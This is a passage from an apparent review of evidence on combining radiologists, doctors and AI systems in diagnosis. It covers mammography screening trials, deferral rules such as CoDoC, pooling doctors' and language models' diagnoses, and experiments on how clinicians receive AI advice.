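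The trial's main outcome was the interval cancer rate, and its aim was to show that AI did not raise this rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its aim but did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates the result by reporting the 12% as an established reduction. The AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive only.

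The rise in sensitivity is better established (p = 0.031). Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that sensitivity was also higher with AI among women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are hard to see (71.1% against 60%). But sensitivity rises both when screening catches cancers that would otherwise have appeared before the next round and when it finds cancers that would have stayed hidden for longer. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers. The rates imply 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, so AI prevented at most about 11. Counting both kinds, 420 women in the AI group and 355 in the other group had a cancer diagnosis. Random assignment should have made the number of women with cancer nearly equal in the two groups, so many of the extra cancers would probably have remained hidden until the next round or later, and some might never have caused harm.

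The types of cancer suggest that overdiagnosis explains only part of the increase. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade, which is the least likely to become dangerous. The next screening round should provide better evidence, because cancers that AI found early should be missing from it.

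Detection with AI may have improved during the trial. Lång and colleagues reported that AI-supported screening found 20% more cancers than double reading among the first 80,000 women. Subtracting those women from the final totals gives detection rates for the rest of about 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 4.6 without it, a difference of more than 50%. The radiologists may have learned when to trust the AI by seeing what happened to the women they recalled, although a difference of this size between the two periods could still be due to chance.

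MASAI tested the whole procedure at once, so it cannot separate the effects of the scores, the marks and the instruction about extra-high-risk women. It also took all its readings from one Swedish unit, where 16 radiologists, most of them very experienced, used one make of mammography machine and one AI program.

### Results from other countries

The largest study outside Sweden is PRAIM, which covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and in the AI group at least one of them used the AI. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. Slightly fewer women were recalled with AI (37.4 against 38.3 per 1,000).

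Radiologists in PRAIM chose whether to use the AI for each mammogram, so the study was not randomised. Some preferred to use it for mammograms it had already labelled normal and read the more suspicious ones with their usual software. This left more cancers in the comparison group. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with the AI and 6.0 without it, so the statistical correction more than doubled the AI's apparent benefit. Eisemann and colleagues tested the correction in several ways and got similar results, but PRAIM's result depends more on this correction than MASAI's does on any assumption.

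PRAIM found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of these extra cancers were in situ. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a more serious concern in PRAIM than in MASAI.

Korea's AI-STREAM study is more relevant to countries where one radiologist reads each mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists in the study found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recalls. The review also pooled AI-STREAM with two Swedish trials and found a detection rate 13% higher with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 17% lower to 55% higher. It advises against using the pooled figure because the trials compared different arrangements.

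With AI, Danish breast screening detected 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, up from 7.0, while the share of healthy women recalled fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. A much larger British trial, now under way, will enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites to test whether AI can replace the second reader, Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*.

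### Why MASAI cannot show complementarity

MASAI shows that screening with AI and one or two radiologists is better than screening with two radiologists alone. It had no group in which the AI decided by itself, so it cannot show that the team outperformed the AI. Lång and colleagues did not run the AI on the control group's mammograms during the trial, but they planned to store the images for reanalysis with newer programs.

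Their results for the first 80,000 women do allow a rough estimate. The table covers the half who were screened with AI, except for a few hundred whom the program failed to score.

| AI score | Women | Radiologists | Women recalled | Cancers found | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 36,815 | One | 440 | 36 | 8% |
| 10, below the top 1% | 2,385 | Two | 227 | 72 | 32% |
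| Extra-high risk | 490 | Two | 189 | 136 | 72% |

An AI that recalled every woman with a score of 10 would have recalled 2,875 women. It would have found the 208 cancers in the lower two rows, plus any that the radiologists had wrongly dismissed. Earlier research with the same program suggests that about 45% of interval cancers get a score of 10. If that was true here, the AI would have caught about 28 interval cancers from this part of the trial, for a total of about 236. The team found 244 cancers at screening and recalled 861 women.

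This suggests that the radiologists added a great deal, mainly by clearing healthy women whom the AI had scored as high risk. The estimate is weaker evidence than a real test of the AI alone, because women whom the radiologists cleared had no further tests. If the AI flagged a cancer in one of these women and it remained undiagnosed throughout the follow-up, the estimate does not count it as a detection. The radiologists also had information that the AI lacked. Of the 440 recalls in the first row, 114 were for symptoms the woman had reported, such as a lump.

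The same table shows that radiologists added little for women with scores of 1 to 7. These 30,464 women made up three-quarters of the total, and screening found only six cancers among them, or about one for every 5,000 mammograms read.

### AI alone on the same women

A second Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing the AI by itself. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and an AI program, Insight MMG, independently assess the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists with access to all the AI's output met to decide whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found.

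| First readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 |

The AI did about as well as two radiologists, and it made different mistakes. It missed 23 of the 269 cancers, while the two radiologists both missed 19. Replacing one radiologist with the AI raised the number of cancers found by 4%, and Eisemann and colleagues note that it also lowered recalls by 4%. Hospitals that use two radiologists therefore have good reason to consider the change.

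The comparison with the AI alone is less clear. Adding a radiologist to the AI raised the number of cancers found from 246 to 261, but an extra reader could never have lowered it. Any alarm led to a meeting, so each new reader could find more cancers or cause unnecessary meetings and false alarms, but could not overrule a correct alarm. The higher count therefore shows complementarity only in sensitivity. "AI alone" is also a misleading name, because two radiologists reviewed every mammogram the AI flagged.

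The trial can't give the true sensitivity of any arrangement either, because women whom nobody flagged had no further tests. Researchers can reduce this problem by running AI on old mammograms and counting the interval cancers that came later. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* did so for 7,789 cancers, of which screening had found 5,977. If the AI had flagged the 3% of mammograms with the highest scores, the cancers would divide as follows:

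| | In the AI's top 3% | Not in the AI's top 3% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening by radiologists | 4,871 | 1,106 | 5,977 |
| Interval cancer | 344 | 1,468 | 1,812 |
| Total | 5,215 | 2,574 | 7,789 |

The radiologists found 77% of the cancers, and the AI would have flagged 67%. Someone who always chose correctly between the two could have found 81%, so the AI could have added only a small gain. The AI alone would have flagged 80% of the cancers if it had flagged a tenth of all mammograms, but the European programmes above recalled only about 2% to 4% of women.

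These figures are biased against the AI, because a cancer counts only if the radiologists found it or it came to light soon afterwards. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes researchers making the same point about AI alarms that seemed false at first, some of which may prove, with longer follow-up, to have been early warnings. The AI did not necessarily detect an interval cancer in the top 3%, since a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast may have caused the high score.

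AI does better in comparisons with a single radiologist. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, the AI and the first radiologist had almost the same sensitivity (68.3% and 68.6%) when researchers set the AI's cut-off to give the same specificity. The study described by The Hospitalist found an AUC of 0.93 for the AI and 0.88 for human readers, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI systems in these screening studies seem to have been roughly as good as one radiologist, and to have matched two when radiologists reviewed what the AI flagged. That makes complementarity more plausible here than in written cases where the AI is much better than humans.

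Newer AI may not change this as much as its scores suggest. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but it did no better on interval cancers (44.5% against 45.0%). The program had improved at finding cancers that radiologists were already finding, much as Amin and colleagues' model predicts. Such an improvement could still save radiologists' time, but it would add little to the number of cancers the team finds.

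### Correct alarms that radiologists may have dismissed

A team benefits from the extra cancers an AI finds only if radiologists act on what it flags. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, radiologists at the ScreenTrustCAD meetings recalled far fewer women when only the AI had flagged the mammogram. The table gives these results per 1,000 flagged mammograms.

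| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | Cancers found | Recalls per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 46 | 10 | 5 |
| Only one radiologist | 142 | 5 | 29 |
| Both radiologists but not the AI | 572 | 14 | 40 |
| The AI and one radiologist | 386 | 97 | 4 |
| All three | 826 | 282 | 3 |

The meetings' decisions look like automation neglect. A woman flagged by one radiologist was three times as likely to be recalled as a woman flagged only by the AI, yet the AI's flags led to twice as many confirmed cancers. The meetings also recalled more than half of the women whom both radiologists but not the AI had flagged, although only one in 40 of those recalled had cancer.

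Another explanation is that the meetings may have been reasonable to dismiss most of the AI's lone alarms, even if they missed some cancers. The researchers point out that these alarms may involve signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. The meetings recalled only the most suspicious 5% of the women flagged by the AI alone, and the other 95% may have been much less likely to have cancer. If one in 100 of the dismissed women had cancer, the meetings missed about as many cancers in this group as they found. But recalling all 1,000 women to find the roughly 20 cancers in total would mean 50 recalls per cancer, slightly more than the 40 that the meetings accepted when both radiologists were suspicious.

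Radiologists in MASAI also dismissed most of the AI's strongest warnings, recalling only 38.9% of the women it labelled extra-high risk. Their instructions were to recall all of these women except obvious false alarms. Hernström and colleagues see this as evidence that radiologists must have the final say, because the radiologists kept false alarms low. But the earlier results by score suggest that they may have recalled too few of these women. Among women with scores of 1 to 9, the radiologists recalled 11 healthy women for each cancer they found. Among those at extra-high risk, they recalled 53 healthy women and found 136 cancers, so recalling some of the other 301 might have found more cancers with an acceptable number of false alarms.

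Even without AI, radiologists can dismiss a finding that turns out to be cancer. In *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, women who were cleared only after radiologists discussed their mammograms were more likely to have cancer later than women whom both readers had cleared from the start.

In PRAIM, if a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts, and these led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. That is probably too strong, because a second radiologist read every mammogram and might have found some of the cancers.

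Radiologists also recalled some women whose mammograms the AI had labelled normal, but few of these recalls found cancer. Among the 154,891 such mammograms in the AI group, they recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers, or about one for every 95 recalls, compared with one for fewer than three recalls after accepted alerts. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms labelled normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

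The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and nobody yet knows how many of the women involved had cancer. If the cancer rate was a quarter of the 19% found among the accepted alerts, the radiologists dismissed about 55 cancers that the AI had flagged. Eisemann and colleagues plan to check the rejected alerts against diagnoses made over the following two to three years.

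## Ways of dividing cases or pooling opinions, tested on recorded decisions

Radiologists in the German PRAIM study rejected about half of the AI alerts they saw. To avoid losing the AI's input this way, a hospital could use a fixed rule to determine the final answer. The rule could send each case to either the AI or a clinician, which is called deferral, or combine their separate opinions by arithmetic.

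Researchers can test rules for dividing cases or pooling opinions without involving patients. They take past cases that a clinician and an AI assessed separately and whose diagnosis is known, apply the rule to the recorded answers, and score the result. The clinician never saw the AI's answer, so it can't have caused anchoring or overreliance. The chest X-ray calculation that divided cases between radiologists and an AI was one such test.

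### A worked example of deferral

In the example with 1,000 cases, the AI alone scores 850 and the doctor alone 780. Suppose the AI also states its confidence in each answer, from 50% (a guess between "disease" and "no disease") to 100%, and that the cases divide as follows:

| AI's confidence | Cases | AI right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 65% | 150 | 85 | 110 |
| 65% to 80% | 150 | 109 | 114 |
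| 80% to 90% | 200 | 170 | 155 |
| Above 90% | 500 | 486 | 401 |

The hospital chooses a cut-off. The AI decides every case in which its confidence is above the cut-off, and the doctor decides the others without seeing the AI's answer.

| Cut-off | Cases for the AI | Cases for the doctor | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (AI decides all) | 1,000 | 0 | 850 |
| 65% | 850 | 150 | 875 |
| 80% | 700 | 300 | 880 |
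| 90% | 500 | 500 | 865 |
| Doctor decides all | 0 | 1,000 | 780 |

With a cut-off of 80%, the AI handles 700 cases and gets 656 right, while the doctor handles the other 300 and gets 224 right. The team's total of 880 is higher than either member's score alone, and the doctor reads 70% fewer cases. Team A, whose doctor read all 1,000 cases and chose well between the two opinions, scored 877.

Raising the cut-off to 90% lowers the score, because the AI is more accurate than the doctor on the 200 extra cases. The right cut-off therefore depends on both the doctor's and the AI's accuracy, and on the doctor's time. Going from 65% to 80% requires 150 more readings and adds only five correct diagnoses, so a hospital short of doctors might settle for 65%.

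### Deferral by confidence in breast screening

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, applied this idea to German mammograms with a rule that set two cut-offs for the AI's score. The rule cleared women who scored below the lower cut-off and flagged those who scored above the upper one. For scores in between, it used the radiologist's original decision.

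They set the cut-offs on one group of women and tested them on others, including 2,793 with cancer and 80,058 without it from two screening sites whose data had not been used to develop the AI. The table shows the results at those two sites for three pairs of cut-offs.

| Reader or rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correctly cleared by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
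| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Deferral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Deferral, set to save the most reading | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Deferral, set to find the most cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI alone was worse than the average radiologist on both measures, but in the main setting the team did better than either of them on both. This was possible because the AI performed much better on the cases it was confident about, with an AUC of 0.982 compared with 0.951 overall. If six in 1,000 women have cancer, the team in the main setting would find about one more cancer per 6,400 women than a single radiologist and raise about ten fewer false alarms per 1,000 women.

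The study compared deferral with a single radiologist, although German programmes use two. Its data included only cancers that screening had found, leaving out interval cancers. Two readers therefore had a sensitivity of 100% by definition, and the AI could not be credited with finding cancers they had missed. This means the study can't show whether deferral would outperform double reading. Vara, the company that developed the AI, funded the work and employed several of the researchers.

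### Training a rule on joint records

A cut-off on the AI's confidence treats all uncertain cases alike, but a clinician may be good at some of them and poor at others. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show how to train an AI that takes this into account. The ideal rule is to defer when

chance that the clinician is right on this case ≥ chance that the AI's best answer is right

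Nobody knows these two chances, so the AI has to learn them from joint records, meaning past cases with the image, the clinician's answer and the correct diagnosis. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the list of possible answers. The AI gives each answer a score, with the scores adding up to 1, and training adjusts the AI to make this penalty small:

penalty = −log(score of the correct diagnosis) − log(score of "defer"), with the second term counted only if the clinician was right

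Suppose that 70% of the patients with a certain kind of image have the disease, and that the clinician diagnoses 85% of them correctly. With enough data, training gives "disease" a score of 0.70/1.85 = 0.38, "no disease" 0.30/1.85 = 0.16 and "defer" 0.85/1.85 = 0.46. "Defer" scores highest, so the case goes to the clinician. If the clinician diagnosed only 60% correctly, the scores would be 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the AI would answer "disease". Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimizing the average penalty always leads to the ideal rule, a property statisticians call consistency.

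The proof assumes an AI flexible enough to learn any pattern. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that when the AI is limited to simpler patterns, the 2020 penalty and its extensions do not guarantee that training will find an error-free team, even if the AI could form one with the expert.

Training an AI to diagnose and to defer at the same time lets it concentrate on cases that the clinician gets wrong. Mozannar and Sontag compared this joint method with one that trains the AI and a model of the person separately, then follows whichever seems more likely to be right. They tested both on small photographs of animals and vehicles, using real people's labels as the human answers. People alone were right about 95.2% of the time, compared with 96.3% for the joint method and 95.1% for the separate one. With the joint method, the AI answered about half of the photographs itself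 and was right on 99.2% of those.

Their medical test is weaker evidence because it used a simulated expert instead of real radiologists. The simulated expert's accuracy on chest X-rays depended on whether the image showed a support device, such as a tube. In one version, the expert was always right if there was a device and right 70% of the time otherwise. The team outperformed both members, but a real radiologist's strengths are unlikely to depend on such a visible marker.

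In another of their experiments, dividing cases widened a gap in errors between groups. They measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets as offensive when they were in African-American English than when they were not. The gap was 0.23 for the AI alone and 0.03 for a simulated human moderator, but 0.45 when the separately trained method divided the tweets between them. A hospital would therefore have to check a deferral rule's errors for each group of patients, even if it had already checked the AI and the doctors separately.

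### CoDoC

Hospitals usually can't retrain a commercial AI. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, developed CoDoC, a deferral rule that needs only the AI's score for each patient. They train it as follows:

1. They collect the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the final diagnosis for a set of past patients.
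2. They estimate how the scores are spread in four groups: sick and healthy patients whom the clinician flagged, and sick and healthy patients whom the clinician cleared. They smooth these estimates so that a few unusual patients don't determine the rule.
3. For each score, they calculate whether following the clinician or the AI would give better results, using a chosen balance between sensitivity and specificity.
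4. CoDoC then defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician does better.

CoDoC was tested on mammograms from Britain and the US, and on chest X-rays from Bangladesh used to help decide who needed a sputum test for tuberculosis. Each cell lists sensitivity, then specificity. The British rows show results for the settings meant to give high specificity.

| Test | Clinicians | AI alone | CoDoC |
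|---|---|---|---|
| British mammograms, deferring to two readers | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 68.3%, 96.9% |
| British mammograms, deferring to one reader | 62.7%, 92.8% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 64.4%, 96.5% |
| American mammograms from New York | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% | 96.7%, 90.9% |
| Tuberculosis, third AI product | 89.4%, 62.4% | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% |
| Tuberculosis, fifth AI product | 89.4%, 62.4% | 92.8%, 69.1% | 91.8%, 71.7% |

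The most impressive result is for British double reading, where CoDoC raised fewer false alarms than two readers, found at least as many cancers, and cut readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. The paper's summary reports 25% fewer false alarms, although the specificities in the table imply about 20%. Unlike Leibig and colleagues, Dvijotham and colleagues counted cancers diagnosed up to 39 months after the mammogram, so their definition did not automatically give the two readers perfect sensitivity.

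Some of the other claims are less secure. Dvijotham and colleagues write that CoDoC with one reader was more accurate than double reading while using 15% of a single reader's time. But its sensitivity was 64.4%, compared with 67.6% for double reading, so it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers in the test. They treated a sensitivity up to five points lower as acceptable, but a screening programme might not. The New York test had only about 30 cancers, so the ten-point gain in sensitivity over the AI is a difference of three women. The gain in specificity there is much better established.

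CoDoC improved on three of the five tuberculosis products but not on the two strongest. To find out whether a better rule could have helped those two, Dvijotham and colleagues let a rule defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores and trained it on the test patients. Even with this unfair advantage, it did hardly better than the AI alone. No rule based only on the AI's score could therefore have helped much, although a rule that also used the image might have.

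*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) reports that a similar system for staging liver scarring on CT scans cut radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%. The radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the AI was better at recognising early scarring, and deferral depends on such differences.

### Patients who look the same to an algorithm

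An AI can be confident and still lack information that the doctor has. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) therefore look for groups of patients whom the algorithm cannot tell apart, then check whether a physician can. They choose a class of models, such as all neural networks of a certain design, and call a group indistinguishable if no model in the class makes predictions more than slightly related to which patients in the group have the disease.

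Suppose such a group has 200 patients, of whom 100 are ill. The best the algorithm can do is give everyone a 50% chance, which makes the mean squared error 0.25. If a doctor flags 70 of the ill patients and 30 of the healthy ones, the team can give flagged patients a 70% chance and the others 30%, and the error falls to 0.21. Alur and colleagues prove that the gain in each group is at least

4 × (covariance between the doctor's opinion and the disease)²

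apart from a small allowance for any predictive power the models still have within the group. The covariance is 0.10 here, so the formula gives exactly the gain of 0.04. If the doctor's opinion is unrelated to the disease in some group, the method ignores it there.

Alur and colleagues tested a way to identify in advance the patients for whom a physician's judgement would improve an algorithm's prediction. On X-rays of patients who might have a partly collapsed lung, the physicians did not outperform the algorithms on average, but their judgement improved the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and the method could identify these patients. Human judgement also added a lot in cases where several models agreed. Sending cases to a doctor only when the models are unsure is therefore risky, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistake, and a doctor who could have corrected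 it would not see the case.

### Pooling the diagnoses of doctors and language models

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) uses both the physicians' and the models' answers to each case, whereas deferral uses only one. The study drew on 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis, and 40,762 answers from physicians, most of them still in training. Five language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed their five most likely diagnoses for the same cases.

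The researchers first matched different names for the same disease. Each diagnosis then scored 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. They multiplied these points by a weight based on the accuracy of the physician or model that made the list. All physicians shared one weight, while each model had its own. The researchers set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested the pooled lists on the rest.

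Suppose a model with a weight of 1 lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while a physician with a weight of 0.8 lists the clot first. The clot scores 1.3 (0.5 from the model and 0.8 from the physician) and pneumonia scores 1, so the pair ranks the clot first, even though the model is more accurate.

Pooling one physician with one model gave better results than either alone. Adding a physician helped every model, including the four that outperformed the average physician, though the strongest model gained least. The study's figures on missed diagnoses also indicate the upper limit of the gain, because a pooled list can contain the correct diagnosis only if at least one member named it.

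| Correct diagnosis listed by | Strongest model | Weakest model |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 66% | 46% |
| One physician | 51% | 51% |
| At least one of the two | 76% | 66% |

Adding one physician could therefore raise the strongest model's rate by at most about 10 percentage points and the weakest model's by about 20. A group of five physicians could raise the strongest model's rate by up to about 19 points.

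Pooling worked because the members' wrong answers usually differed. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom ranked the same wrong diagnosis first, though two models did so more often. With thousands of possible diseases, two separate lists are unlikely to agree by chance, so agreement is good evidence that a diagnosis is right. This doesn't apply to yes-or-no questions, because everyone who is wrong gives the same answer.

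The result contrasts with the American trial in which doctors gained little from consulting GPT-4. The tasks and scoring differed, but Zöller and colleagues show that arithmetically combining doctors' own answers with a model's can improve on the model's answers alone.

The gain would probably be smaller in practice. Zöller and colleagues call their result an upper bound, since editors may have chosen cases for their teaching value and left out many ordinary ones. The models also had to name five diagnoses, while a physician could stop at one, so the physicians' 51% might have been higher if they had also had to name five. No doctor saw a pooled list before deciding on a diagnosis.

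Because asking several doctors about every patient would be expensive, Zöller and colleagues suggest asking for another human opinion only when the first doctor and the models disagree, or when the doctor is unsure.

### A proposal to separate the roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, a researcher at Harvard Medical School, and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed in 2025 that radiologists and AI should have separate roles. Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues (2026), in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, summarise a talk in which Rajpurkar described three ways to do this:

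- **AI first:** the AI takes the patient's history and drafts recommendations, which a clinician reviews.
- **Doctor first:** the doctor interprets the case and the AI builds on the result, for example by making a video that explains a scan to the patient.
- **Case allocation:** the AI reads some cases and clinicians read the others.

The deferral studies support only allocating cases between clinicians and AI. If the AI writes a draft first, the clinician reviewing it can still anchor on it or wrongly reject it, problems that separate readings avoid. Having the doctor diagnose first protects the doctor's judgement, but an AI that only explains the diagnosis cannot make it more accurate.

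Rajpurkar also proposed that the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure. But the AI would be uncertain about the cases left to clinicians, so its advice could make them less accurate, as uncertain predictions did for radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment. The proposal could still work if the AI decided alone only when very confident and offered advice only when at least fairly confident.

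### What could change in a working clinic

All these results assume that clinicians would answer as they did in the records. Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every mammogram the AI cleared and every warning it gave. Radiologists in PRAIM used the same two features, a "normal" label and a late warning, in ordinary screening. Eisemann and colleagues reported that radiologists found more cancers with the AI, which supports the general approach. But the radiologists could overrule both features, so PRAIM did not test the simulated rule, in which the AI's confident answers were final. The Swedish MASAI trial did not test that rule either, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

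The cases left for clinicians would also have a higher cancer rate. Suppose six of 1,000 women have cancer and the AI clears 630 women, almost all of them healthy. The radiologist then reads the other 370 mammograms, with a cancer rate of about 16 per 1,000. Finding cancer more often might keep the radiologist alert, or it might lead to more false alarms. Leibig and colleagues write that the referred cases have about the same cancer rate as screening in general. That can be true only if the radiologist also doesn't read the mammograms that the AI confidently flags, but in the procedure they propose for clinics, a radiologist does read them.

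A rule can also fail because the patients or the AI have changed. In the worked example, suppose a new hospital's scanners make the AI less accurate, so that it is right on only 375 of the 500 cases where its confidence is highest. If nothing else changes, the team with the 80% cut-off scores 769, below the doctor's 780. An update to the AI could have a similar effect by changing what its confidence scores mean.

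The evidence on such changes is fairly encouraging so far for hospitals with local records. Dvijotham and colleagues tried CoDoC at an American centre whose patients the mammogram AI had not trained on. The AI did worse there, but after the researchers retrained the deferral rule on 8,783 local cases, the team's sensitivity was 6.9 percentage points higher than that of the centre's radiologists (95% interval 0.4 to 13.2). In Britain, CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader whose decisions it had not trained on. A hospital may therefore not need separate records for each radiologist, at least within one screening programme. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses the harder problem of experts who change over time.

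Hospitals still need local records because, as Peng and colleagues proved, no way of combining the two members' probabilities is guaranteed to be safe if it relies on those probabilities alone. But a hospital that adopts deferral stops collecting these records for the cases it leaves to the AI, since no doctor reads those cases. To notice when the rule has gone wrong, the hospital would have to keep having a doctor read a random sample of them too.

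### Whether the gain shrinks as AI improves

Several of these results suggest that clinicians add less when the AI is better. The strongest language model gained least from a physician's diagnoses, and the two strongest tuberculosis products gained nothing from deferral. In the study by Zöller and colleagues, the strongest model missed the correct diagnosis in 34% of cases, and a physician listed it in 30% of those, so the largest possible gain was 10 percentage points. If the model had missed it in only 10% of cases and the physician's rate had stayed the same, the largest possible gain would have been 3 points. All the AI systems in these studies are much weaker than those of late 2026.

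How much the gain shrinks depends on what the clinician knows. Mozannar and Sontag point out that if the correct diagnosis is defined as what expert radiologists see in an X-ray, a good enough AI could learn to read it perfectly and would never need to defer. But a physician who has examined the patient may know something the X-ray doesn't show. The test by Alur and colleagues can show whether the physician has such knowledge, but a hospital would have to repeat it for each new AI, because a better model may distinguish between patients that the old one could not.

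## Changes to how clinicians receive advice, tested with people

Rules that divide cases or pool opinions keep the AI's answer from the clinician. A hospital that wants its clinicians to see the answer can change when it appears, what accompanies it, or how much they must think before accepting it. Researchers have tested such changes on people making decisions. Each change can affect how people use good advice as well as bad.

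### Committing to a reading before seeing the AI

A radiologist who sees the AI's answer first may anchor on it, and recording an opinion before seeing it might prevent this. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this idea with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's probabilities and warning flags together with the X-ray. The other eight saw them only after recording their answers, which they could then change. The majority opinion of 10 to 13 radiologists was used as the correct answer.

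The AI alone was right on 94% of findings, radiologists who saw its output at once on 91%, and those who committed to an answer before seeing it on 90%, so neither arrangement achieved complementarity. Those who committed first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, equivalent to about 5% of their disagreements with the AI. These changes could have altered their accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points, so the AI barely helped them.

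Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's output reduced anchoring. The AI flagged any finding to which it gave at least a 60% probability. Radiologists who saw its output from the start reported 48% of the findings just above that cut-off (60% to 65%) and 20% of those just below it (55% to 59%). Among radiologists who committed first, the figures were 40% and 25%. Since they hardly changed their answers after seeing the output, most of their 15-point gap must come from differences between the findings themselves. The flag therefore probably explains a little under half of the 28-point gap in the other group.

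Reducing anchoring did not improve diagnosis. On findings that experts seldom dispute, radiologists who committed first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less often when it was right (94% against 96%). At those rates, committing first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong on more than a third of findings, and this AI was wrong on about 6%. With so few radiologists, these differences could be due to chance.

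### GPT-4 as a first or second opinion

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases and scoring as the American trial in which GPT-4 barely helped doctors. This time, 70 doctors pasted the whole case into a version of GPT-4 with standing instructions for working with a clinician. For 27 doctors, the model gave its diagnoses first. The other 43 answered first, then pasted in their answers along with the case. The model could also show each doctor where the two opinions agreed and differed, and briefly criticize each diagnosis.

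Doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% with the model as a second opinion and 85% with it as a first opinion. The model alone averaged 87%, although the paper's summary gives 90%, which is close to the median. Both arrangements improved on doctors working alone, but neither outscored the model. However, the trial scored only 30 of the model's own answers, and the remaining gaps could be due to chance.

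The doctors gained roughly 60% to 80% of what they could have gained by copying the model, compared with an eighth in the earlier trial. Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design, because GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both trials. But their doctors were also more used to such models, and pasting in the whole case may alone have produced much of the gain. Including a group that used ordinary GPT-4 with the whole case would have distinguished between these explanations.

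Whether the doctor or the model answered first made no clear difference to the total score. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16). One possible reason is that the model anchored on the doctors' answers, even though it was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor answered first, but only 3% of the time when the model answered first.

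Software could avoid this by having the model analyse the case before receiving the doctor's answer, even if the doctor sees the analysis only later.

### Forced reflection

Medicine already uses checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to make doctors reconsider a quick judgement. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested similar measures, called cognitive forcing functions, on 199 online workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

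Some workers saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to ask for them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first. The table combines these last three designs, which did not differ clearly.

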